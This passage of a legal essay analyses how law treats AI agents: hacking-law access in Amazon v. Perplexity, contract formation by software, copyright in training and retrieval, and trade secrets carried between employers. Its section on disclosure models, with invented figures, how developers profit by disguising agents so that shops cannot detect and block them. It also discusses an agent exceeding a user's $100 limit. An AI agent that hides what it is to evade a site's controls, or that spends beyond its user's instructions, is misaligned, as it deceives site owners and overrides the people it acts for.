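The Act requires intentional entry, which is harder to attribute to a user whose agent acts autonomously. A user might tell an agent to keep the house supplied for under $400 a month and then forget about it. The agent would decide when to log in to Amazon and what to buy, perhaps 50 times a year, and the user wouldn't know about any of the visits beforehand. On the court's reading, the agent can't be the one who entered, however advanced it becomes, so either the user or the developer entered, or nobody did.

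ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) expects the developer's control over an agent's specific interactions with a website to become a central issue. That seems right, but the purpose of the visits should count too. A user's permission to shop covers 50 visits to buy groceries, but it is a poor reason to excuse visits that collect prices for the developer.

### User choice against the owner's control

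The best argument for Perplexity is that people should be able to delegate a task they may lawfully do themselves. McCarthy adds an argument about competition. Amazon earns money from advertisements and product placement as well as from sales, and an agent that buys the best toaster under $100 ignores the advertisements and placement. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and a "Buy for Me" feature that does on other companies' websites much what Comet does on Amazon's. If Amazon could invoke a criminal law against any assistant it disliked, it could decide which competing assistants its customers might use.

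Amazon replies that a site owner has to answer for what happens inside customers' accounts. An agent that misreads a page or is tricked by a fraudster can spend a customer's money and expose their address and order history. With Comet, screenshots of private pages also go to another company's servers. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

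Trade groups for news publishers, retailers and airlines also filed briefs in the case. Publishers have an interest in it even apart from copyright. If a subscriber's agent reads 40 articles and returns a one-page summary, the publisher pays to serve 40 pages, and no human sees the advertisements on them.

Amazon has a better case for knowing when an agent is present than for excluding every agent. A shop that can recognise agents can watch for fraud, limit their speed or ask the customer to confirm large orders. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of danger from Comet limited. Lost advertising revenue gives Amazon a reason to compete with an assistant, but it doesn't justify accusing the assistant's maker of hacking. Publishers have a stronger reason to exclude agents than Amazon does if advertising pays for most of what they publish.

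### Terms of service

Site owners who lose under the CFAA can still win a claim for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access without authorisation. The trial court then found that the scraper, hiQ, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

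A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and only the customers have clearly agreed to Amazon's terms. The message that Muse users saw described an unauthorised agent's access as a violation of conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the agent's entry counts as the customer's, the breach probably does too. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's posts, asks what Perplexity's escape from liability means for its users. Attributing the agent's entry to them kept them from being accomplices to hacking, but it may have made them the easiest people to sue for breach of contract.

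Contract liability is still much milder than criminal liability, and the Supreme Court gave a reason to keep the two apart in *Van Buren*. It warned that treating every breach of a website's terms as a crime would cover a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts.

### Contracts made by software

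American law has long allowed software to make binding contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms, and a program can also form one with a human. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official commentary, that includes acts done through the person's software.

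The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower than the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts must use other law to decide whether the action is attributable to that person. UETA's drafters had simple programs in mind, but in their commentary they anticipated software that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

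Neither statute has a clear rule for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose a shopper sets a $100 limit and the agent buys a toaster for $180. If a human assistant did this with the shopper's account and card, the shop could probably hold the shopper to the purchase, because the shopper had made the assistant appear authorised. The assistant might then owe the shopper the extra $80. If the shop knew about the $100 limit, the shopper would owe nothing and the shop could pursue the assistant.

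With software, the shopper is probably bound in the first case too, but can't recover $80 from a program. The developer could pay, though its terms of service may disclaim liability. If the shop knew of the limit, the shopper would have to rely on the law of mistake, which can release someone from a contract when the other side had reason to know of the error. That might help if the agent orders 1,000 toasters for a family's kitchen, but probably not if it buys one that is somewhat too expensive.

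UETA protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel if the website gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must also act promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The provision refers to an error made by the individual, so it may not cover an error made by their AI agent. It also encourages shops to add a confirmation page, which is of little use to a shopper whose agent clicks through it.

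In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The platform had reversed the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. It found no such knowledge and ruled for the seller. That method suits a program that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent whose programmer never chose a price or anticipated the trade.

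### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for what their software tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But according to another page on the airline's website, which the chatbot had linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel.

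Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

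The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, failing to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, rather than enforcing the chatbot's offer as a contract. A company whose agent gave wrong information despite careful testing might therefore escape liability. But the tribunal put the cost on the party that could correct the chatbot. If it had accepted Air Canada's argument, the airline could have avoided paying for wrong answers by moving them from a web page to a chatbot.

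### Limits built into software

Desai and Riedl think software design can prevent many of these disputes. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the ways programs connect to each other can discipline AI agents, perhaps more effectively than legal rules discipline people. They also want developers to make it easier for users to stop or correct an agent, and they would leave humans responsible for what it does.

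In the toaster example, the shopper's $100 limit could be set in the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions. A $180 order would then fail, whatever the agent decided. A human assistant's promise to spend no more than $100 offers less protection, because the assistant can break it. The shop could also offer agents a separate interface that accepts searches and orders but not changes of address.

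These controls work best for limits that a computer can check. A spending cap won't stop the agent from buying a bad toaster for $90, or one that earns the agent's developer a commission. The controls also require companies to cooperate. Amazon and Perplexity had no agreed interface, so the Assistant used pages designed for people, and each company changed its software to defeat the other's. Desai and Riedl's approach is promising for agents that a shop has agreed to admit, but it doesn't settle which agents the shop must admit.

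### Disclosure and disguise

Agency law gives human agents a reason to reveal that they are acting for someone else. An agent who contracts openly for a named principal usually isn't a party to the contract, while one who conceals the principal is personally bound by it. An AI agent can't be bound by a contract, so this rule doesn't discourage it from passing as its user.

The present rules on websites favour disguise. In August 2025 Amazon told automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Such a notice keeps out software that identifies itself and obeys. Even if the Assistant had identified itself, it would have had no permission to enter customers' accounts. Since the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a developer with Comet's design also faces little risk under the CFAA if it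 doesn't identify its software. But disguise can fail. Amazon blocked Muse, which it says didn't identify itself. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $1 per order and its agent tries to buy from ten shops, six of which refuse any agent that identifies itself. The developer earns $4 with an open agent, meaning one that identifies itself, and $9 with a disguised agent that only one shop detects. Disguise is therefore more profitable unless the penalty for being caught is $5 or more. Now suppose the law lets shops refuse open agents only for a specific reason, such as a record of fraud, and one shop has such a reason. The developer then also earns $9 with an open agent, so even a small penalty makes disguise less profitable.

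McCarthy wants courts to separate malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software that functions as the user's chosen interface". A sensible way to do this would be to protect agents only when they identify themselves. Giving them a claim to enter would go further, because website owners would lose the freedom to refuse them, and a legislature is better placed than a court to decide which businesses should lose that freedom. The penalty for disguise should fall mainly on the developer. If Amazon closes a customer's account because an agent hid what it was, it punishes someone who may not know how the agent identifies itself, while the developer who chose the disguise loses at most one user.

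## Learning from copyrighted works

People who read a newspaper rarely have to think about copyright, but it may limit what an agent does with the articles, even if the agent is allowed to open the newspaper's website. Copyright also limits the developer, which may have trained the agent's model on the same articles years earlier.

### Why people can read without a licence

US copyright law gives owners exclusive rights, mainly to copy a work, adapt it, distribute copies and perform or display it in public, but reading is not one of them. Someone who borrows a thriller from a library, works out how the author builds suspense and writes a rival thriller owes the author nothing. Reading a printed book makes no copy in the legal sense, because a copy must be stored in a physical object and the law has never treated a reader's memory as one. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts,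 ideas, methods or a general style, so the reader would infringe only by reproducing the expression, for example by writing out a chapter from memory and selling it.

A language model can't learn from a thriller unless someone copies it. Before training, the developer has to download the thriller, clean up the file and store it in a dataset. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that a model starts with random numbers, called weights, and that training adjusts them a little at a time until the model turns inputs into the expected outputs. The Office looks for possible infringement at four points: collecting the data, training, retrieving documents while answering a user, and producing output.

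A person's reading therefore falls outside copyright altogether, while a developer's copying falls inside it and needs an excuse. In the United States the usual excuse is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a different purpose or character from the original. A parody usually qualifies and a cheaper edition doesn't.
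- **The nature of the work.** Copying a factual work is easier to justify than copying a novel.
- **The amount copied.** Courts consider how much the copier took and whether the purpose required that much.
- **The effect on the market.** Courts ask whether the use would replace sales or licences of the original, especially if many people did the same.

The defendant has to prove fair use. Infringement doesn't require intent to infringe, so a company can be liable even if it believed its software was copying lawfully. But copying whole works can be fair use. Google scanned millions of library books without permission, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled this fair because the scans were used for a search tool that showed readers only short snippets.

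### Judge Alsup's schoolchildren

AI developers often argue that a model learns from books much as a person does, and so should be as free to learn. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, was the first judge to accept a version of this argument, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

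On June 23, 2025, Alsup ruled on these acts separately. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his summary. He found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with searchable ones. But Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library".

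Alsup compared AI training with human learning twice. When considering the purpose of the use, he wrote that Anthropic's models had trained on the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different, according to *Key fair use ruling clarifies when books can be used*. When considering market harm, he answered the authors' complaint that Claude would produce competing books by saying they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same.

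Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren was more persuasive because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's output reproduced their work. If a model writes a thriller that borrows only another thriller's pacing, it takes no more than a human rival could lawfully take. But unlike the schoolchildren, Anthropic copied the books. Alsup excused that copying because he found that it had a transformative purpose, and he could have reached that finding without the comparison.

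The comparison also counts against developers who pirate books, since an aspiring writer still has to buy or borrow what he reads. Alsup called piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the pirate used the copies for training and immediately discarded them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces the passage. Alsup added there that he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains how he distinguished earlier cases in which courts found copying fair. The libraries that supplied Google already owned authorised copies, and the video game companies in *Sega* and *Sony v. Connectix* had copied cartridges they had bought.

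Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the piracy claims were heading for trial. Anthropic settled them for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid a trial. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained and kept the books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and overstates its significance by calling it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material.

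### Judge Chhabria's flood

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta won, but Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren as "inapt", because a model lets one person "generate countless competing works" with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

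Chhabria called the resulting harm market dilution. It doesn't depend on a model reproducing anyone's book. Suppose readers buy 5 million copies of new romance novels a year across 10,000 titles, an average of 500 per title. If total sales stay the same, 40 more titles by graduates of a writing course would lower the average to 498, while 40,000 more by people using AI would lower it to 100. Legal Newsline quotes Chhabria's view that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market" in this way.

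The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* suggested that training on copyrighted works would be illegal in most cases, according to *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). That remark wasn't needed for the decision, so it isn't binding. Meta won because the authors who sued "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, 2025). Since the case was not a class action, other authors can still sue Meta and bring better evidence.

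Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to be widely read, dislikes the theory. Its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that AI has so far tended to help people research, learn and create rather than replace them. A more basic objection is that copyright protects authors against copying but not against competition. If a school trained 40,000 novelists, established writers would lose sales and have no claim. Chhabria answers that the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of the use, and that the use here is copying the authors' books.

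That answer seems to read the statute correctly, but it makes the harm hard to prove. A model trained on 100,000 romance novels would probably write just as well without any one of them, so the author of a single novel could struggle to show that copying it cost her anything. The authors together have a much better case. Mass Law Blog suggests that if dilution needs a remedy at all, legislators might handle it better than courts, for example by having developers pay into a collective licence.

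### Human learners have no blanket immunity

In May 2025, a month before either ruling, the Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. Its advice doesn't bind courts, but its reasoning goes further than Chhabria's. The Office points out that the law doesn't excuse everything people do to learn. For example, a student can't claim fair use for copying every book in a library for his own education.

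The law professor Robert Brauneis argues in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that people who learn by reading don't infringe copyright because reading isn't copying. When they copy to learn, they have to justify it like anyone else, and they sometimes fail. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at the oil company had photocopied eight articles from a journal it subscribed to and filed them for his research. A federal appeals court found that this was not fair use, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence to make the copies.

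The Office also argues that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training uses perfect copies and produces a system that can write at superhuman speed. Chhabria makes the same point about speed. The argument about perfect copies applies better to the dataset than to the model, which retains some passages word for word but not most of its training text.

Developers who compare training a model to human reading are asking courts to extend a reader's freedom to the model, though the developers themselves would benefit. They would also get more than a human reader has, because the reader's freedom has never included a right to make copies. The comparison is a good reason to allow output that borrows only ideas, but a weak reason to excuse the copying done to train the model, which courts must judge under the four fair use factors.

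### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court ruled against the developer, in a case that looked quite different from those against Anthropic and Meta.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service lawyers use to find court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law, and link them to the passages they summarise. Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. The opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how the company did it:

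1. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos.
2. LegalEase's writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into legal questions.
3. Under each question they put four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The great ones were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross converted the memos into a format a computer could read and trained its system on them.

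Ross argued that training on headnotes was different from showing them to lawyers, because its users saw only passages from public court opinions. The court accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But it found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both Westlaw and Ross ultimately used the headnotes to help lawyers find law.

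*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the other factors in full. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which slightly favoured Ross. Ross had copied less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court asked whether it had needed to copy any. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. As for the effect on the market, Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

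*Ross* is a limited test of the comparison with human learning, because humans did the copying at issue when they turned headnotes into questions. A law student who had made flashcards the same way and sold them to Westlaw's customers would probably have lost too. But a lawyer could study Westlaw for years, memorise the law and start a competing service without owing Westlaw anything, as long as the lawyer didn't copy the headnotes.

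On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that the contractors' copying counted as its own. A company whose AI agent prepares training data should expect the same treatment, since it would be odd if no one were responsible for the copying just because software had replaced the contractor.

### What *Ross* leaves open

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it wrote nothing new. A chatbot that writes poems, code and recipes is harder to describe as a substitute for any one of the works it trained on. The court didn't decide whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly.

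Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, that the reasoning in *Ross* threatens developers of generative models. It probably does threaten some of them. After the decision, a developer can't show that its purpose is transformative just by pointing out that customers use the model and not the copied work. A company that trains a model on a newspaper's reporting in order to sell news summaries looks much like Ross, while one that trains a general-purpose model on the same newspaper, among millions of other sources, looks more like Anthropic.

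Mills reads the decision more broadly, as holding that training isn't fair if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its reasons is narrower and mentions direct competition and a highly similar purpose. The broader idea has more support in the 2025 trial ruling, discussed in Sag (2025), *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, where Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. This reasoning is circular because an owner could always claim to have lost the fee the developer would have paid if it had needed a licence. Mass Law Blog raises this objection and notes that Chhabria also rejected that logic. The objection had less force in *Texaco*, since publishers were already selling licences for photocopies.

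Authors Alliance, which filed a friend-of-the-court brief for Ross (Authors Alliance, 2025), argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the Third Circuit got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the language of the judicial opinion, state the law accurately and use no more than 800 characters if possible, which leaves them few choices. The Third Circuit thought they had enough, since they decided which points to cover and which facts to include. That is a reasonable answer for a collection of headnotes, but less so for a single sentence stating a settled rule of law. The criticism matters beyond this case because strong protection for short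 factual summaries would let companies gain some control over public information by summarising it first.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the decision almost immediately in pending cases. The largest are the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still undecided in November 2026.

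### Training, reading and keeping

Most of the litigation is about training, but people often confuse training with two other things an AI agent does when it works. For example, a homeowner might ask an agent whether a heat pump would suit an old house. The agent opens twelve articles, writes a one-page answer and saves some of what it found for next time.

| Act | Copies | Nearest human act | Who mainly benefits |
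|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | A stored dataset, and sometimes passages in the weights | Years of study | The developer and all its users |
| Reading at run time | A temporary copy of each page | Reading for a friend | The user who asked |
| Keeping what it read | A lasting copy in the agent's memory or a shared database | Photocopying for a filing cabinet | The user, or the developer if it shares the copy |

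A ruling on one of these acts doesn't settle the others. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies of similar books was not.

The user's own freedom matters most when an agent reads works at run time. The homeowner could have read the twelve articles and told a neighbour what was in them, because copyright does not protect facts about heat pumps. The homeowner's browser would have copied each page to display it, and a publisher that puts a page online expects that. An agent that copies a page to read it for one person does little more than the browser.

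Copyright law might not count some of the agent's copies. The statute requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration", and in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) a federal appeals court found that data held for 1.2 seconds didn't qualify. A screenshot that an agent keeps until it finishes a ten-minute task might qualify. The same court held that when a customer orders a recording from a company's automated system, the customer makes the copy. That helps a developer whose user picked the article, but it is less clear who makes the copies when the agent picked all twelve articles. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* it didn't matter under the hacking law that the Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, but it might matter a lot under copyright, because the developer then holds a copy on its own computers.

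The Copyright Office treats retrieval as copying that needs its own fair use analysis. It thinks such copying is less likely to be transformative when the system summarises the articles it retrieves than when it links to them, because summaries can harm the market for the articles. Suppose a publisher earns 2 cents in advertising per article visit, and 100,000 people who would have visited ask their agents instead. If 5,000 of them click through, the publisher loses $1,900. No single user has done anything unusual, but the developer has built a service that replaces visits on a large scale.

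In November 2025, a federal judge in New York let publishers proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied their articles too closely and replaced them. The ruling addressed only the publishers' allegations, so it doesn't establish that summaries infringe. A summary that takes only facts should be lawful even if it draws many readers away from the publisher, but one that follows an article's structure and wording paragraph by paragraph may not be.

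Keeping copies is harder to justify, though people may sometimes do it. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that viewers could record a television programme at home to watch it later. By analogy, a homeowner's agent could probably save an article until the homeowner has time to read it. *Texaco* suggests a limit for businesses that build up files of articles instead of paying for more copies. If the developer puts the saved article into a database that serves all its customers, that copy is closer to those in Anthropic's central library than to a home recording. An agent can avoid most of the problem by saving facts, such as the noise level of a particular heat pump, and deleting the article.

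Attribution therefore works well for reading at run time, and works for saved copies, if the court counts the agent's copy as the user's only while the agent uses it for that user. It doesn't work for training, because the developer trains the model before the user asks for anything.

### The European opt-out

The European Union relies less on judging each use after the fact. Under its 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. For works published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. A developer in Europe can therefore check for an opt-out before copying, while one in the United States may have to wait years for a court to weigh the four fair use factors. But the European rule puts the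 burden on owners, and an author who does not know about machine-readable opt-outs may lose the chance to refuse.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception, which allows analysis, didn't cover these copies. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output.

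### What each rule rewards

A rule based on lawful acquisition gives developers a reason to buy books and keep the receipts. If Anthropic had bought the 480,000 books in the settlement second-hand for $10 each, it would have spent about $5 million instead of $1.5 billion. The rule is clear enough for engineers to follow, but authors gain little from it, since they earn nothing on a second-hand sale and one royalty on a new one. It can also discourage record-keeping, because download logs are the best evidence against a developer. Courts can reduce that problem by holding the developer to its burden of proof and refusing to assume that a book of unknown origin was bought. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

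Lawful acquisition is also harder to define for a web page than for a book. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 under the US law against breaking digital locks. Such claims give developers a reason to respect paywalls even if a court later finds that the training was fair use.

If market harm decides the case, developers have a reason to license works that their products might replace. A company building a news assistant, for example, would license newspapers before poetry. But a developer often doesn't know during training what its customers will later do with the model, and market dilution depends on how many books those customers produce and sell. A large developer can buy licences to be safe, while a small one may have to avoid the material. If lost licence fees count as harm, the first developers to sign licences also help to prove that a market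 exists. That weakens their own defence for everything they didn't license, so their lawyers may advise them not to sign.

A rule based on whether output resembles protected works encourages developers to filter output. Anthropic had filtered Claude's output to stop infringing text from reaching users, which made its case easier in *Bartz*. Filters are inexpensive and protect authors against the most obvious harm, but they don't prevent dilution, and a crude one may stop a critic from quoting two lines of a poem. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter also wouldn't cure an infringement already in the weights. That gives developers a reason to remove duplicate texts before training, since models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in the training data.

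Filters that look only for matching words could have a worse effect on agents that summarise. A developer that penalises its model only for repeating eight words in a row may end up with a model that rewrites an article sentence by sentence, changing every seventh word. The publisher would lose the same readers and find the copying harder to prove. It would be better to train the model to take the facts it needs from several articles and link to each of them, as a careful human researcher would for a client.

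## Carrying knowledge from one employer to another

Many employers try to stop workers from using what they learned on the job to help a competitor. They usually do this with a non-compete agreement, in which the worker promises not to join or start a rival business for some time after leaving. Most US states enforce these agreements if their length and geographical reach are reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law. California has had a statute against non-competes since 1872.

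### Why workers may take their skills elsewhere

The leading case on that statute is the Supreme Court of California's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised not to do similar work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving. The firm argued that he could still practise his profession for other clients, but the court held the promise void. It reasoned that the legislature had chosen open competition and employee mobility, and that people have a right to work in the occupation they choose. It didn't decide whether an employer may use a non-compete to protect trade secrets. The current statute, published as Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16600* (2026), requires courts to void employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a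 business.

The federal government tried to go almost as far in May 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a rule against nearly all new non-competes. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop their appeals and removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026. State law therefore decides most disputes, though Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions* expects the agency to keep challenging individual employers. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* reports a series of new state laws protecting healthcare workers.

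*The New Cognitive Property*, a 2015 article by the law professor Orly Lobel, argues that non-competes are part of a wider pattern in which employers now control the inputs to innovation, such as skill, experience and professional contacts, as well as outputs such as inventions. Patent and copyright law deliberately leave ideas and know-how free for everyone, but employers restrict the use of some of them through non-competes, broad confidentiality agreements and bans on dealing with former clients. Some employers have done this without asking workers to sign anything. Starting in 2005, Apple, Google and other technology companies secretly agreed not to hire one another's staff, and the Justice Department filed a complaint against them in 2010.

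Lobel's case for mobility rests largely on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully write down. It spreads mainly when people change jobs or work together, so a contract that stops a worker from moving also stops the knowledge from moving with them. One study she cites found that inventors left states that enforce non-competes strictly for more lenient ones at a 25% higher rate, even with California and Connecticut excluded. In an online experiment by Lobel and On Amir, participants who had accepted limits on their future work did worse at their tasks and quit more often. Employers answer that they will train people less if rivals can hire them afterwards, but Lobel cites evidence that companies invest less in research and training where courts enforce non-competes strictly. States differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that the law caused these differences.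 The experiment avoids that problem, but it involved short tasks rather than careers.

### General skill and trade secrets

Even in California, a worker may not take an employer's trade secrets. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) defines a trade secret as information a business can use that is valuable and secret enough to give it an advantage over others. A worker's general knowledge, skill and experience don't count as trade secrets. According to Hrdy's *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), courts in all fifty states accept this exclusion.

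Hrdy points out a tension between two rules. An employer may share a secret with its staff and keep its legal protection, but the protection ends if the information becomes part of their general skill. The second rule frees workers to use some information that nobody outside the company knows, because they need it to continue in their profession. Hrdy finds that many courts miss this. They ask only whether outsiders know the information, or whether the worker knew it before taking the job.

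A worker who changes jobs can't leave her memory behind, either. *Can't Get It Out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) explains that the earliest cases held people liable for memorising secrets in order to take them, but didn't distinguish this from remembering them by accident. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at its rival Quaker for about five months, because he could hardly avoid relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's prices and plans. California's courts reject that reasoning because it gives the employer a non-compete that the worker never signed.

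### An agent that has worked for a rival

Firm A makes cardboard boxes and hires an AI agent to negotiate prices with supermarkets. Over 10,000 negotiations its results improve. Firm B, another box maker, then hires the agent from the same developer. By that time the agent's work for A has produced three useful pieces of knowledge:

- A lists a pallet of boxes at $1,000 but will accept $820. This is a trade secret.
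- One supermarket chain always accepts the third offer. A and B could argue about this one. Lobel notes that courts often protect customer lists that include details such as past orders.
- Offering faster delivery usually works better than cutting the price. In a human negotiator, this would be general skill.

Whether any of this reaches B depends on how the developer built the agent. There are at least four routes, one of which is the skill file, a reusable package of instructions, tools and workflows. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) describes skill files as a way to turn human experience into software.

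| Route | What it is | Could the $820 figure travel? | Can the developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes the agent saves and rereads in later tasks | Yes, word for word | Yes, by deleting the note |
| Skill file | Written instructions for a type of task | Only if someone, or the agent, writes it in | Yes, by editing the file |
| Fine-tuned weights | A version of the model trained further on A's negotiations | Perhaps, in a form nobody can read | Reliably only by discarding that version |
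| General training data | A's records, mixed with other customers' to train the next model | Less likely, but that model reaches everyone | Easily before training, with difficulty afterwards |

No court appears to have decided a case like this. A judge would probably start with A's contract with the developer, which may cover who keeps what. If it doesn't, the three treatments lead to different results.

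Under attribution, what the agent learns while working for A counts as A's learning, and its later bargaining for B counts as B's. B would be liable for using the $820 figure if B knew or had reason to know where it came from. B could use the delivery tactic if other sellers already knew about it. If only A's negotiator had discovered the tactic, a human could probably take it to B as part of her skill. With an agent, there is no worker to whom the skill belongs, so attribution leaves the tactic with A.

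Transferring the privilege would let the agent take the tactic to another employer in its own right, but not the $820 figure. A human who leaves A still has a duty to keep its secrets, but an agent can't owe that duty, so the developer would have to. The developer would also collect the profit, because it could rent the improved agent to every box maker in the country.

Withholding would stop the developer from carrying anything from A to B. A's secrets would be safe, but B's agent would have to relearn what a human recruit would bring on the first day.

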